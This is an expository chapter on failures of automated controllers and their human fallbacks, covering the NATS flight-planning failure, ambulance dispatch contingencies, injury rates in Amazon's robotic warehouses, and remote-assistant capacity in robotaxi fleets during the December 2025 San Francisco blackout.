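The central computer in London kept working with bad data, but the one in UK air traffic control stopped working on 28 August 2023. NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, uses this computer to find the UK part of each flight's route and send it to the air traffic controllers' workstations. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how a single flight plan shut it down.

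At 8:32 a.m. the computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European flight-planning system had added waypoints, which are named positions along a route. The NATS computer identified where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began looking for the waypoint where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

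The computer therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. The designers had programmed the computer to disconnect itself in such a case so that it would not send corrupt data to air traffic controllers. A backup computer took over immediately, received the same plan, made the same calculation and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which would have helped in a fire or hardware fault. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it offered no protection against a programming error. NATS uses more varied software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but said cost was the main obstacle to using it more widely.

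A simpler protection would have been to set the difficult plan aside for a person and carry on with the others. The reviewers thought the design should have done something like this. NATS later discovered that the 2018 version of the software would have done so. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known that the check existed.

The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the computer, it received the plan again and shut down. An engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not bring in the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

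### Why people could not do the computer's work

In a typical busy hour the computer processed about 800 flight plans. People working at seven terminals could enter about 60 an hour by hand, so each plan took one person about seven minutes. At that speed, NATS would have needed about 93 terminals, with a trained person at each, to keep up with the normal flow.

The air traffic system also held processed data for the next four hours of flights. This gave staff some time, but stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route. NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand, so only about half of the reserve was usable at normal traffic levels. In those two hours around 1,600 new plans would normally arrive, and staff could enter 120 of them if they did nothing else.

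In practice they had to concentrate on updating flights already in the air, so NATS reduced the traffic. From 11 a.m. it allowed 360 flights an hour in UK airspace, then 60, and from 1 p.m. only 30. These limits delayed departures from Europe and nearby regions, but could not hold back aircraft that had already taken off or flights from more distant countries.

The reviewers found no reported safety incidents directly caused by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

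NATS calculated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80 per cent of the normal volume by hand during the busiest seven months. Even if they prevented the whole cost of such a failure, they would pay for themselves only if one happened at least every seven to nine years. NATS also expected them to make more errors, and they would get almost no practice, like the operators of Bainbridge's very reliable plants. The reviewers agreed that neither safety nor cost justified such a large staff.

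A failure also creates extra work. In London, people rang again about late ambulances. In aviation, airlines change their plans to avoid the worst delays, and each change needs processing. During a power failure in San Francisco, many robotaxis needed help from remote staff at once. It is therefore too optimistic to assume a normal day's workload when planning a fallback, which is what people and machines do when the central controller fails or they cannot reach it.

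### Designing a workable fallback

A fallback should start by reducing the work to what people can handle. It also needs a deadline for that reduction, because engineers may spend hours hoping that the next restart will work. Suppose the stored flight data stays usable for two hours, restrictions take about 15 minutes to begin, and aircraft already in the air keep arriving for another hour. NATS would then have to request restrictions within 45 minutes of a failure. On 28 August, it first formally contacted Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, two hours and 11 minutes after the failure.

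Acting early can cause unnecessary disruption if the computer comes back after 50 minutes. NATS worried that early warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented, but airlines and airports strongly preferred to have them. A warning that restrictions may follow seems a good compromise, since it lets an airline prepare without cancelling anything yet.

An ambulance service can postpone some routine journeys, but not emergencies such as cardiac arrests. In the early 1990s, London's ambulances made about 1.3 million non-emergency journeys a year and carried about half a million emergency patients. Neighbouring services can also help. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes contingency plans, many involving outside partners and other ambulance services, for computer failures and other incidents. By 2017 the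 service received 1.6 million calls a year, or about 4,400 a day, roughly twice as many as in 1992, so a paper system that was adequate in 1992 might have been overwhelmed.

People also need recent practice. Much of the London training took place well before the computer system went live, and staff had lost some of their skill by the time it did. In 2023, NATS had terminals at its Prestwick centre, but the staff there had no training in entering complete flight plans. The reviewers recommended regular rehearsals involving the whole aviation sector. A report on an earlier NATS failure, in December 2014, had pointed out a lack of joint planning for major incidents.

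Rehearsals should be realistic enough to reveal problems with the fallback. NATS's telephone conference system could not cope with the number of airlines and airports that needed information, and a full-scale exercise would probably have shown this. An ambulance service could run one division on paper for an hour during a quiet period, which would give staff the kind of regular manual practice Bainbridge recommended. It should also occasionally switch off the main server, under supervision, to check that the standby takes over with the equipment staff actually use.

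Local staff need authority to act without the central computer. After 27 October 1992, London's ambulance stations could again choose which crew to send, and the inquiry found that crews were more comfortable with this. But two stations might send crews to the same address, or each might assume that the other had sent one. To prevent this, the service could give each station a fixed area and have crews announce on an open radio channel which call they are taking. Staff also need to know beforehand which decisions they can make, whether they work for an ambulance service or in a shop whose AI manager has gone offline.

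Somebody also needs the authority to get help quickly. NATS made decisions jointly during incidents, with no one in charge. Its engineers followed a procedure that delayed contact with their most knowledgeable colleague for more than three hours. An incident manager authorized to call the manufacturer after, say, 30 minutes might have prevented much of that day's disruption.

Staff who take over from the computer need their own up-to-date record of open calls and crew positions. On 4 November, staff in the London control room could check recordings for missed calls. It would be better to save a list of open calls and crew positions every few minutes on a device that works without the main server. The list should also show when each crew last reported, so that staff can spot outdated positions.

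The service also has to take care when it returns to the computer. If it has used paper for three hours, the computer's process model shows where the crews were three hours ago, and using the model immediately could start the errors of 26 October again. Somebody first has to confirm each crew's position and status, which would take two people 75 minutes for 300 ambulances at 30 seconds per radio call. The service could instead return one division at a time and leave the others on paper until their records are correct. NATS also returned to normal gradually, lifting the last flight restrictions at 6:03 p.m., more than three and a half hours after its computer was working again.

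## Work pace and injuries in robotic warehouses

A warehouse controller can contribute to injuries even when it has accurate information about every shelf, because it affects how fast people work and how often they repeat a movement. By contrast, London's dispatch computer sent ambulances to the wrong places because its information was wrong.

### The goods-to-person cycle

In a goods-to-person warehouse, flat robots slide under tall shelving units and carry them to workers, who stay at small stations. Stowers fill the shelves with stock, and pickers take out what customers have ordered.

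A pick begins when a robot brings a shelf to the station. A screen or a light shows which item to take and from which compartment. The picker reaches or bends for the item, scans it and puts it in a bin. The scan confirms the step, and the screen shows the next item. When the picker has finished with that shelf, the robot takes it away and another moves up, often immediately.

*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) studied the warehouses of one large US online retailer. The robots choose the route and set much of the pace. The worker starts and stops the robot but has to wait for it before the next task. New pickers could start after about an hour of instruction, compared with several weeks under the older methods, because they no longer had to learn where everything was.

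Each scan is recorded with a time, so the scans that move a job forward also measure the worker's pace. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, describes how Amazon uses these records to track tasks per hour, seconds between scans and time without activity. Workers in robotic centres reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for stowing and 450 for picking, or one pick every eight seconds.

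One worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans over a whole shift, or about 277 scans an hour, and trips to the toilet counted toward that average. If he left for five minutes, he had to scan every 11.9 seconds for the rest of the hour to keep up.

Amazon says it bases its expectations on what workers at each site actually achieve, and that most people meet them. However, a pace that most people can keep up for a week may still injure some of them over a year.

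Software also sends warnings to the slowest 5 per cent of workers in some jobs. In October 2020, it warned only those in this group who worked at less than half the expected rate. Without that limit, some workers would get warnings however fast the whole group worked.

### Less walking, more repetition

Suppose a picker with a cart spends 20 seconds walking to each item and 10 seconds reaching for it and scanning it. That makes 120 items an hour. If robots remove the walk, the same picker can handle 360. The picker's arms and back then make three times as many movements an hour, each at the same speed as before, without the rest they used to get during each walk.

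George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports similar differences. Some workers in Amazon's robotic centres described pick rates two to three times as high as in ordinary ones. They found the work less physically exhausting, but so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out".

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compares injuries in Amazon centres with and without robots, using yearly records from 141 centres between 2016 and 2020. In centres with robots, the rate of severe injuries, which made people miss work, was 40 per cent lower, but the rate of less severe injuries was 77 per cent higher.

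The effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind was to begin with. The table starts from Amazon's overall injury rates in 2020. These come from *Failure to Deliver* (2025), in which the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, analyzed the injury records that Amazon gives the government. The table counts light-duty cases, in which the worker moves to easier work, as the less severe injuries.

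| Injuries per 100 workers | Starting rate | With the estimated effect of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Missed work | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Total | 5.9 | 7.4 |

In this example, robots prevent one severe injury per 100 workers and add about two and a half milder ones. A firm that tracks only missed workdays would count the robots as a clear success. But the milder injuries matter too, because a worker with a strained shoulder can be in pain for months and still come to work.

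Simpler comparisons give conflicting results. OnLabor cites an earlier union analysis that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at its other sites. Amazon replies that its overall and lost-time injury rates were both lower at robotic sites in 2022. But Amazon uses these robots mainly for small items and handles large ones elsewhere, so both comparisons also reflect differences in what workers lifted.

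### Amazon's injury record

US employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid. Senate staff calculated Amazon's rate of recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers and compared it with the national rate for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, the benchmark Amazon prefers.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
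| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

In 2023, Amazon employed nearly 80 per cent of workers in warehouses of that size, so this largely compares Amazon with itself. Its injury rate was nearly double that of all other US warehouses, large and small, in every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon objects that small warehouses are a poor match because the buildings it compares have 1,400 employees on average. Size could explain part of the gap, and neither comparison separates the effect of size from that of Amazon's methods.

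The rate has kept falling, to 6.0 in 2024 according to the Strategic Organizing Center, though 38 per cent of Amazon's US workers were at sites where it rose that year. The coalition also calculates, in *'Get back to work'*, that Amazon had 39 per cent of US warehouse workers in 2024 but 56 per cent of the industry's serious injuries, which makes its serious injury rate about twice that of other US warehouses.

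Amazon reports that the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses fell by 16 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and that the 2025 rate was 39 per cent lower than in 2019. Applying the 39 per cent fall to the Senate staff's figure for 2019 gives a 2025 rate of about 5.5. Measuring from 2019 makes the improvement look larger, because the rate that year was 24 per cent higher than in 2017, but 5.5 would still be about a quarter below the 2017 rate. Lost-time injuries did not fall between 2024 and 2025. Strains, sprains and similar injuries make up more than half of Amazon's recordable cases worldwide.

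### Project Soteria

In early 2020 Amazon's injury rate fell about 40 per cent below the 2019 level, and the company investigated why in a project called Soteria. The team analysed 42 possible factors using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Injuries were more common where people handled more items per hour and lifted more weight in total.

At the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people for slow work and gave them unlimited unpaid time off. Soteria's team linked both changes to fewer injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. Each extra 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 per cent lower chance of reporting an injury.

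These figures do not establish cause and effect. A worker whose shoulder already hurts may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury. The pandemic also changed many other things in the warehouses at the same time.

The team recommended keeping the pause in discipline and testing more time off. According to the Senate HELP Committee, senior managers refused because they wanted measures that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries. Soteria later proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between robot-carried shelves.

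Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check this work. Core AI found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury. But it did not have data on individuals over time, so it could not distinguish injury-prone workers from those who had slowed down because they were hurt. It also had no data on workers' target rates. Amazon dropped the proposed gap.

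Amazon calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the analysis. It points out that a judge in Washington state heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, a decision later upheld on appeal. The ruling is a serious setback for the state's case, but it does not establish that the pace is safe.

Amazon also argues that its injury rate has fallen while its deliveries have become faster, and it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers. That is a fair reply to those who equate fast delivery with fast picking, but it doesn't show whether more picks per hour cause more injuries.

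### Project Elderwand

Another Amazon team, working around 2021 under the name Elderwand, tried to find how many items a worker could safely pick. It set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 for each of the nine working hours. Pickers in robotic centres averaged 2,398, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000.

The team estimated that the limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 per cent. The average number of picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But it also estimated that every extra 100 items raises the risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, which implies a reduction of only 3 to 4 per cent, so there is better evidence that the limit would help than there is for how much.

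Elderwand's team proposed that the software stop assigning work and show a break message whenever someone was working too fast. The first trial was meant to measure disruption to the business and was too small to measure injuries.

Amazon says the pilot showed that the breaks were ineffective. According to testimony quoted by the Senate staff, the tool could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. If so, people could still exceed the limit during the pilot, and the results provide little evidence about whether the limit would prevent injuries.

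### Other possible explanations

The same strain can count as severe or less severe, depending on whether the worker stays home or moves to light duty. A company that offers more light duty will report fewer lost-time injuries even if as many people get hurt. This may have happened across Amazon. The Strategic Organizing Center reports that lost-time cases fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 2020 and 2024 while light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5, so the combined rate barely changed, from 5.9 to 5.7.

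The Nation (2024) gives a light-duty rate of 5.1 for Amazon, compared with 1.6 for the rest of the industry. An Amazon representative called the reporting categories subjective and said competitors report under different codes.

But relabelling cannot easily explain the whole difference between robotic and ordinary centres. In the example above, severe injuries fall by 1.0 per 100 workers and milder ones rise by 2.5, so relabelling severe injuries as milder ones could account for at most 1.0 of the rise. Reporting could explain the rest only if robotic centres recorded minor injuries more thoroughly than Amazon's other centres.

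Site age could also matter, since a newer building may have both robots and an inexperienced workforce. Burtch and colleagues found that sprains and strains rose more than cuts, bruises and fractures at busy times such as Prime Day, and that this happened more in robotic centres. This comparison helps account for site age, because a building's age does not change between June and July. It also cancels out any busy-season effect that raised every kind of injury equally at every site.

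Busy periods bring more injuries in general. The Strategic Organizing Center found increases of up to 59 per cent during Amazon's peaks in 2023.

The comparison is weaker at ruling out the effect of new staff. Amazon attributes much of its higher injury rate in 2021 to hiring 400,000 people, because newcomers tend to get hurt more often. If robotic centres can train a picker in an hour, they may take on more beginners at busy times. Some of the extra strains could then come from inexperience.

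Robots also change the mix of jobs by taking over walking and hauling, so a larger share of the remaining staff may spend the day picking and stowing. This could raise the number of strain injuries even if no picker worked faster. The increase would still be a result of installing robots, but slowing them down would only partly solve the problem.

A 2022 analysis by an Amazon business team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites, but a weak one or none at several other kinds of site. This fits the idea that pace matters more at robotic sites. An Amazon witness criticised the analysis for ignoring how long people had worked there.

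Kowalski avoids some of these difficulties by comparing 16 centres of one retailer that handled the same products. Among the 1,506 workers who answered his survey, those in robotic centres reported less control over their work than those in centres with hand-pulled carts. Of the people who worked directly with robots, those at goods-to-person stations reported higher physical demands than those who moved around with mobile robots. This suggests that standing in one place while a machine brings the work is hard on people outside Amazon too, though the survey did not count injuries.

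The evidence makes it likely that goods-to-person robots reduce severe injuries and increase strains, and that work pace causes some of the increase, though nobody has measured how much.

### Putting limits into the controller

Like the heavy lift in the assignment problem, repetition affects the controller's plan only if somebody includes it as a cost or a rule. If p_t is the number of items a worker picks in hour t, Elderwand's limit could become two constraints:

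Σ_t p_t ≤ 1,940 and p_t ≤ 216 for every hour t

The hourly limit prevents a worker from picking 320 items an hour for six hours and then sitting idle. The controller already receives every scan, so it can count each worker's picks and hold back the next shelf when the worker reaches the limit.

It could also leave a gap between shelves. If an average picker, at 266 items an hour, takes three from each shelf, a 10-second gap would reduce the rate to about 213. The firm would have to lower its expected rate too, or pickers would rush through each shelf to make up the lost time.

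Job rotation is another option. Soteria's team tested it at a Washington warehouse from April to June 2021, moving pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of the shift. Muscle and joint injuries fell by half. The average pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but by the end it was above its starting level. This is the most encouraging result in the Amazon documents, though the test covered only one site for three months.

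A picker who spends a quarter of the shift on another job handles about 1,800 items at 266 picks an hour, which is within Elderwand's limit, but 2,025 at 300 an hour, which is over it. The other job also has to use the body differently. Moving from picking to stowing may only mean reaching into the same shelves in the opposite direction, so the controller should count both toward the limit.

These limits cost money because keeping to 1,940 picks would require about 24 per cent more picking hours for the same number of orders, unless rested workers became faster or made fewer mistakes. A firm could start with rotation, which seems to cost least, and add a limit on picks where strains remain common.

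### The federal settlement and quota laws

In December 2024 Amazon settled with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), just before trials in 10 cases were due to start. The company-wide agreement aims to reduce back and other strain injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Boost Worker Safety Nationwide to Settle OSHA Cases* (2024) says Amazon must assess the risks of these injuries across its facilities, update the assessments every year and introduce controls. Amazon also agreed to pay $145,000, according to ISHN's *In First-of-its-Kind Move, OSHA Settles With Amazon Over Hazardous Working Conditions* (2024).

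Amazon stresses that OSHA withdrew all but one of its citations for such hazards. A requirement to introduce controls could lead to adjustable benches and better carts without changing the pace of work.

State quota laws address pace more directly. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and of the penalty for missing it. It also forbids quotas that prevent people from taking their breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York and other states followed, and by December 2024 the Senate HELP Committee counted four states that required employers to disclose quotas. A federal bill with similar rules would also make OSHA write a standard for preventing strain injuries. It was reintroduced in September 2024 with support from both parties (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2024).

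California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over quotas in June 2024, and Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas. The dispute shows a weakness in disclosure laws, because a target that depends on how fast everyone else worked that week is much harder for an employer to write down than "300 items an hour". A law could deal with this by requiring that the controller show each worker the current target and the rate that would trigger a warning.

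There is little evidence yet on whether these laws reduce injuries. The fine shows only that California enforces its law, and disclosing quotas does not by itself slow the robots. Because OSHA publishes injury records for individual warehouses, researchers could compare one company's sites in neighbouring states before and after a quota law took effect in one of them.

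## One person assisting many machines

A warehouse picker deals with one robot at a time, and the next robot can wait a few seconds without harming anyone. Someone assisting a fleet of robotaxis may get several requests at once, and each waiting car may be blocking a road. The company therefore has to decide how many cars one person can look after.

### Fan-out

Engineers call the number of machines one person can handle at once the fan-out. It depends on how long a machine can run unattended (neglect time, NT) and how long a person then needs to get it going again (interaction time, IT). A full cycle lasts NT + IT, and each machine takes up IT of the person's time, so the number of machines that fit into one cycle is:

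fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an inspection robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. One person can handle 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots, because five can run while the sixth gets help.

This works only if the robots need help in turn. If two of them stop at the same moment, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

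fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 2 minutes on average, the estimate drops from 6 to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell found that a machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to work out what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In their drone simulation, including these delays cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected, the prediction fell by 36 per cent.

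In another simulator study, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation were clearly worse with 16. The results suggested that people start to do badly when they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. This threshold is a more useful guide for robotaxis than the number of missiles, because a robotaxi needs help far less often than a missile does.

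### Forty-three robotaxis each

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, which works out at about 34 rides an hour for each assistant on duty.

The fleet has since grown. A June 2026 recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles. If Waymo still had 70 assistants, each would cover about 55 vehicles, but it has not published a newer staffing figure. The service had expanded from six cities to 13 operating areas by November (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Press reports say Waymo is planning a fleet of 20,000, which would need about 470 assistants on duty at 43 vehicles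 each.

Whether 43 cars are too many for one assistant depends on how often the cars need help, which Waymo keeps secret. If each request takes 45 seconds and the car stands still until it gets an answer, one request per hour of driving gives a fan-out of 3,600/45 + 1 = 81, and an assistant with 43 cars is busy 54 per cent of the time. Two requests an hour reduce the fan-out to 41, just below the 43 Waymo needs, and three reduce it to 27.

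The next table applies this to the whole fleet. Seventy assistants can answer 5,600 requests an hour.

| Requests per car for each hour of driving | Requests an hour at first | Share of capacity | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 54% | Almost nobody waits |
| 2 | 6,000 | 107% | It grows to about 130 cars |
| 3 | 9,000 | 161% | It grows to more than 1,000 cars |

In the last row, about 400 cars would be waiting after 10 minutes. The queue would keep growing until more than a third of the fleet was standing still and so sending no new requests.

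Waymo's assistants share one pool of requests, so on a normal day somebody is nearly always free. If each assistant instead handled a separate group of 43 cars and requests came at random, a car would wait about 50 seconds on average, even at 54 per cent load. Pooling works when cars happen to need help at different times, but it can't do much when something happens to hundreds of them at once.

### How a request travels

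In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how their remote assistants work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers who give information to human truckers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants answer one request and move on, without watching particular cars.

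McNamara's letter describes what happens when a car's software meets something ambiguous:

1. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free assistant with the right certificate for that kind of request.
2. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path, perhaps around an obstacle.
3. The car's software checks the reply against what is happening on the road, then uses or rejects it.
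4. The assistant returns to the pool.

An assistant takes seconds on average to answer a car's request for help, and the software usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. In one example, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to cross the path.

Waymo describes this help as advice because the car's software does all the steering and braking and can reject a suggestion. Engineers call this remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a distant person operates the controls. It also differs from a takeover, in which a driver inside the car suddenly has to take the wheel. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a safe place to pull over.

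A person who only gives advice can still determine what the car does. If a car has stopped because its software can't tell whether the way is clear, a one-word answer may be enough to send it forward. Waymo also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour with its wheels at a fixed angle. By February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and change its path. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for somebody to arrive. At Motional, the car stops and proposes a plan, and a remote assistant approves it or suggests another.

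### What the seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the answers. The table combines information from the report and the companies' letters. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | Delay in milliseconds | Where remote staff work | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No |
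| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Up to 333 | United States | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |

The report treats long delays as a serious danger and cites research that 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres, can make remote driving unsafe. For remote assistance, according to the report, neither research nor federal rules have identified a dangerous delay. An extra tenth of a second makes very little difference when a stopped car is waiting for an answer. A five-minute queue matters much more, but the table does not cover queues.

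About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places it serves. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. The other companies require US licences, though Motional makes exceptions for a few people who can't get one because of a disability. Waymo replies that only its US staff handle the most complex events, such as collisions, and that every assistant must pass a test for each type of request.

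Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Radiologists' accuracy can fall noticeably within a morning, so companies should check whether their assistants make more mistakes late in a shift. None of the letters includes an error rate.

All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. May Mobility argued that companies count these sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it reveals little about the software, because the cars settle most requests themselves. It also said that requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. This suggests that its software got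 better at driving around them, but it doesn't show how many sessions remain.

Waymo's argument is reasonable if the question is how well its software drives. But regulators also need to know whether 70 people can cope on a bad day. To judge that, they need the number of requests, how long each takes and how many people can answer them. Companies could give regulators these figures in confidence if they fear competitors.

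In its defence, Waymo says in its letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles it had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. It also hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance in 2025, and the auditors found that it followed the industry's recommended practice. Neither the crash record nor compliance with that practice shows that the service can handle a citywide emergency.

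### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

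Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed its cars to park or return to the depot.

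The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo says some were due to ordinary traffic. The stops involved at most 829 cars, some of which stopped more than once, although the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Staff or emergency crews had to move a car by hand at least 63 times.

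The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if each one had required a 45-second check, 70 assistants could have done them all in 75 minutes, so the total alone doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have come in a short burst or taken much longer than 45 seconds, or only some of the assistants may have had the right certificate. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell which of these it needs to fix.

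*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. City staff recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a bus or tram was stuck for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. There were two queues, one for the cars and one for the people trying to get them moved. Repeat calls had similarly tied up the phones in the London ambulance failure.

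There were problems besides the backlog. Firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., long before requests surged. The city received most of the reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that in such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

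Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025. During an emergency that day, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request fewer confirmations. This seems better than hiring enough people to answer every request, because a larger blackout could overwhelm them too. But when a car doesn't request confirmation, its software has to be right about the intersection without a person checking.

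Zoox, by contrast, told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or move sessions to another centre. A firm could automate this by refusing new rides when the expected wait for an assistant exceeds, say, one minute. Cars would then finish their trips and park while assistants could still help them. NATS similarly limited air traffic when its computer failed.

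### New rules in California

Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout required no new rules because the company had already identified improvements. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city staff, and data on where cars stop and for how long. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

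Waymo's openness remains in dispute. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld the number of stops at a meeting with the commission on 9 January. The company released the figure three weeks later. In March it refused to tell city supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published the two numbers needed to calculate an average.

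The state's motor vehicle department has since adopted stricter rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also send an electronic order to clear an area. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, which adds that the rules set training standards for remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that companies must also report cars that get stuck.

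A 30-second limit would have ruled out the 53-minute call. It does not ensure that anyone can move the car, because a company could answer at once and still have no assistant free to help. A limit on the time taken to clear the road would come closer to what an ambulance crew needs.

### The school bus in Austin

Remote assistants in San Francisco answered too slowly, while one in Austin, Texas, answered quickly enough but incorrectly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport incidents, gives a preliminary account of the Austin case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

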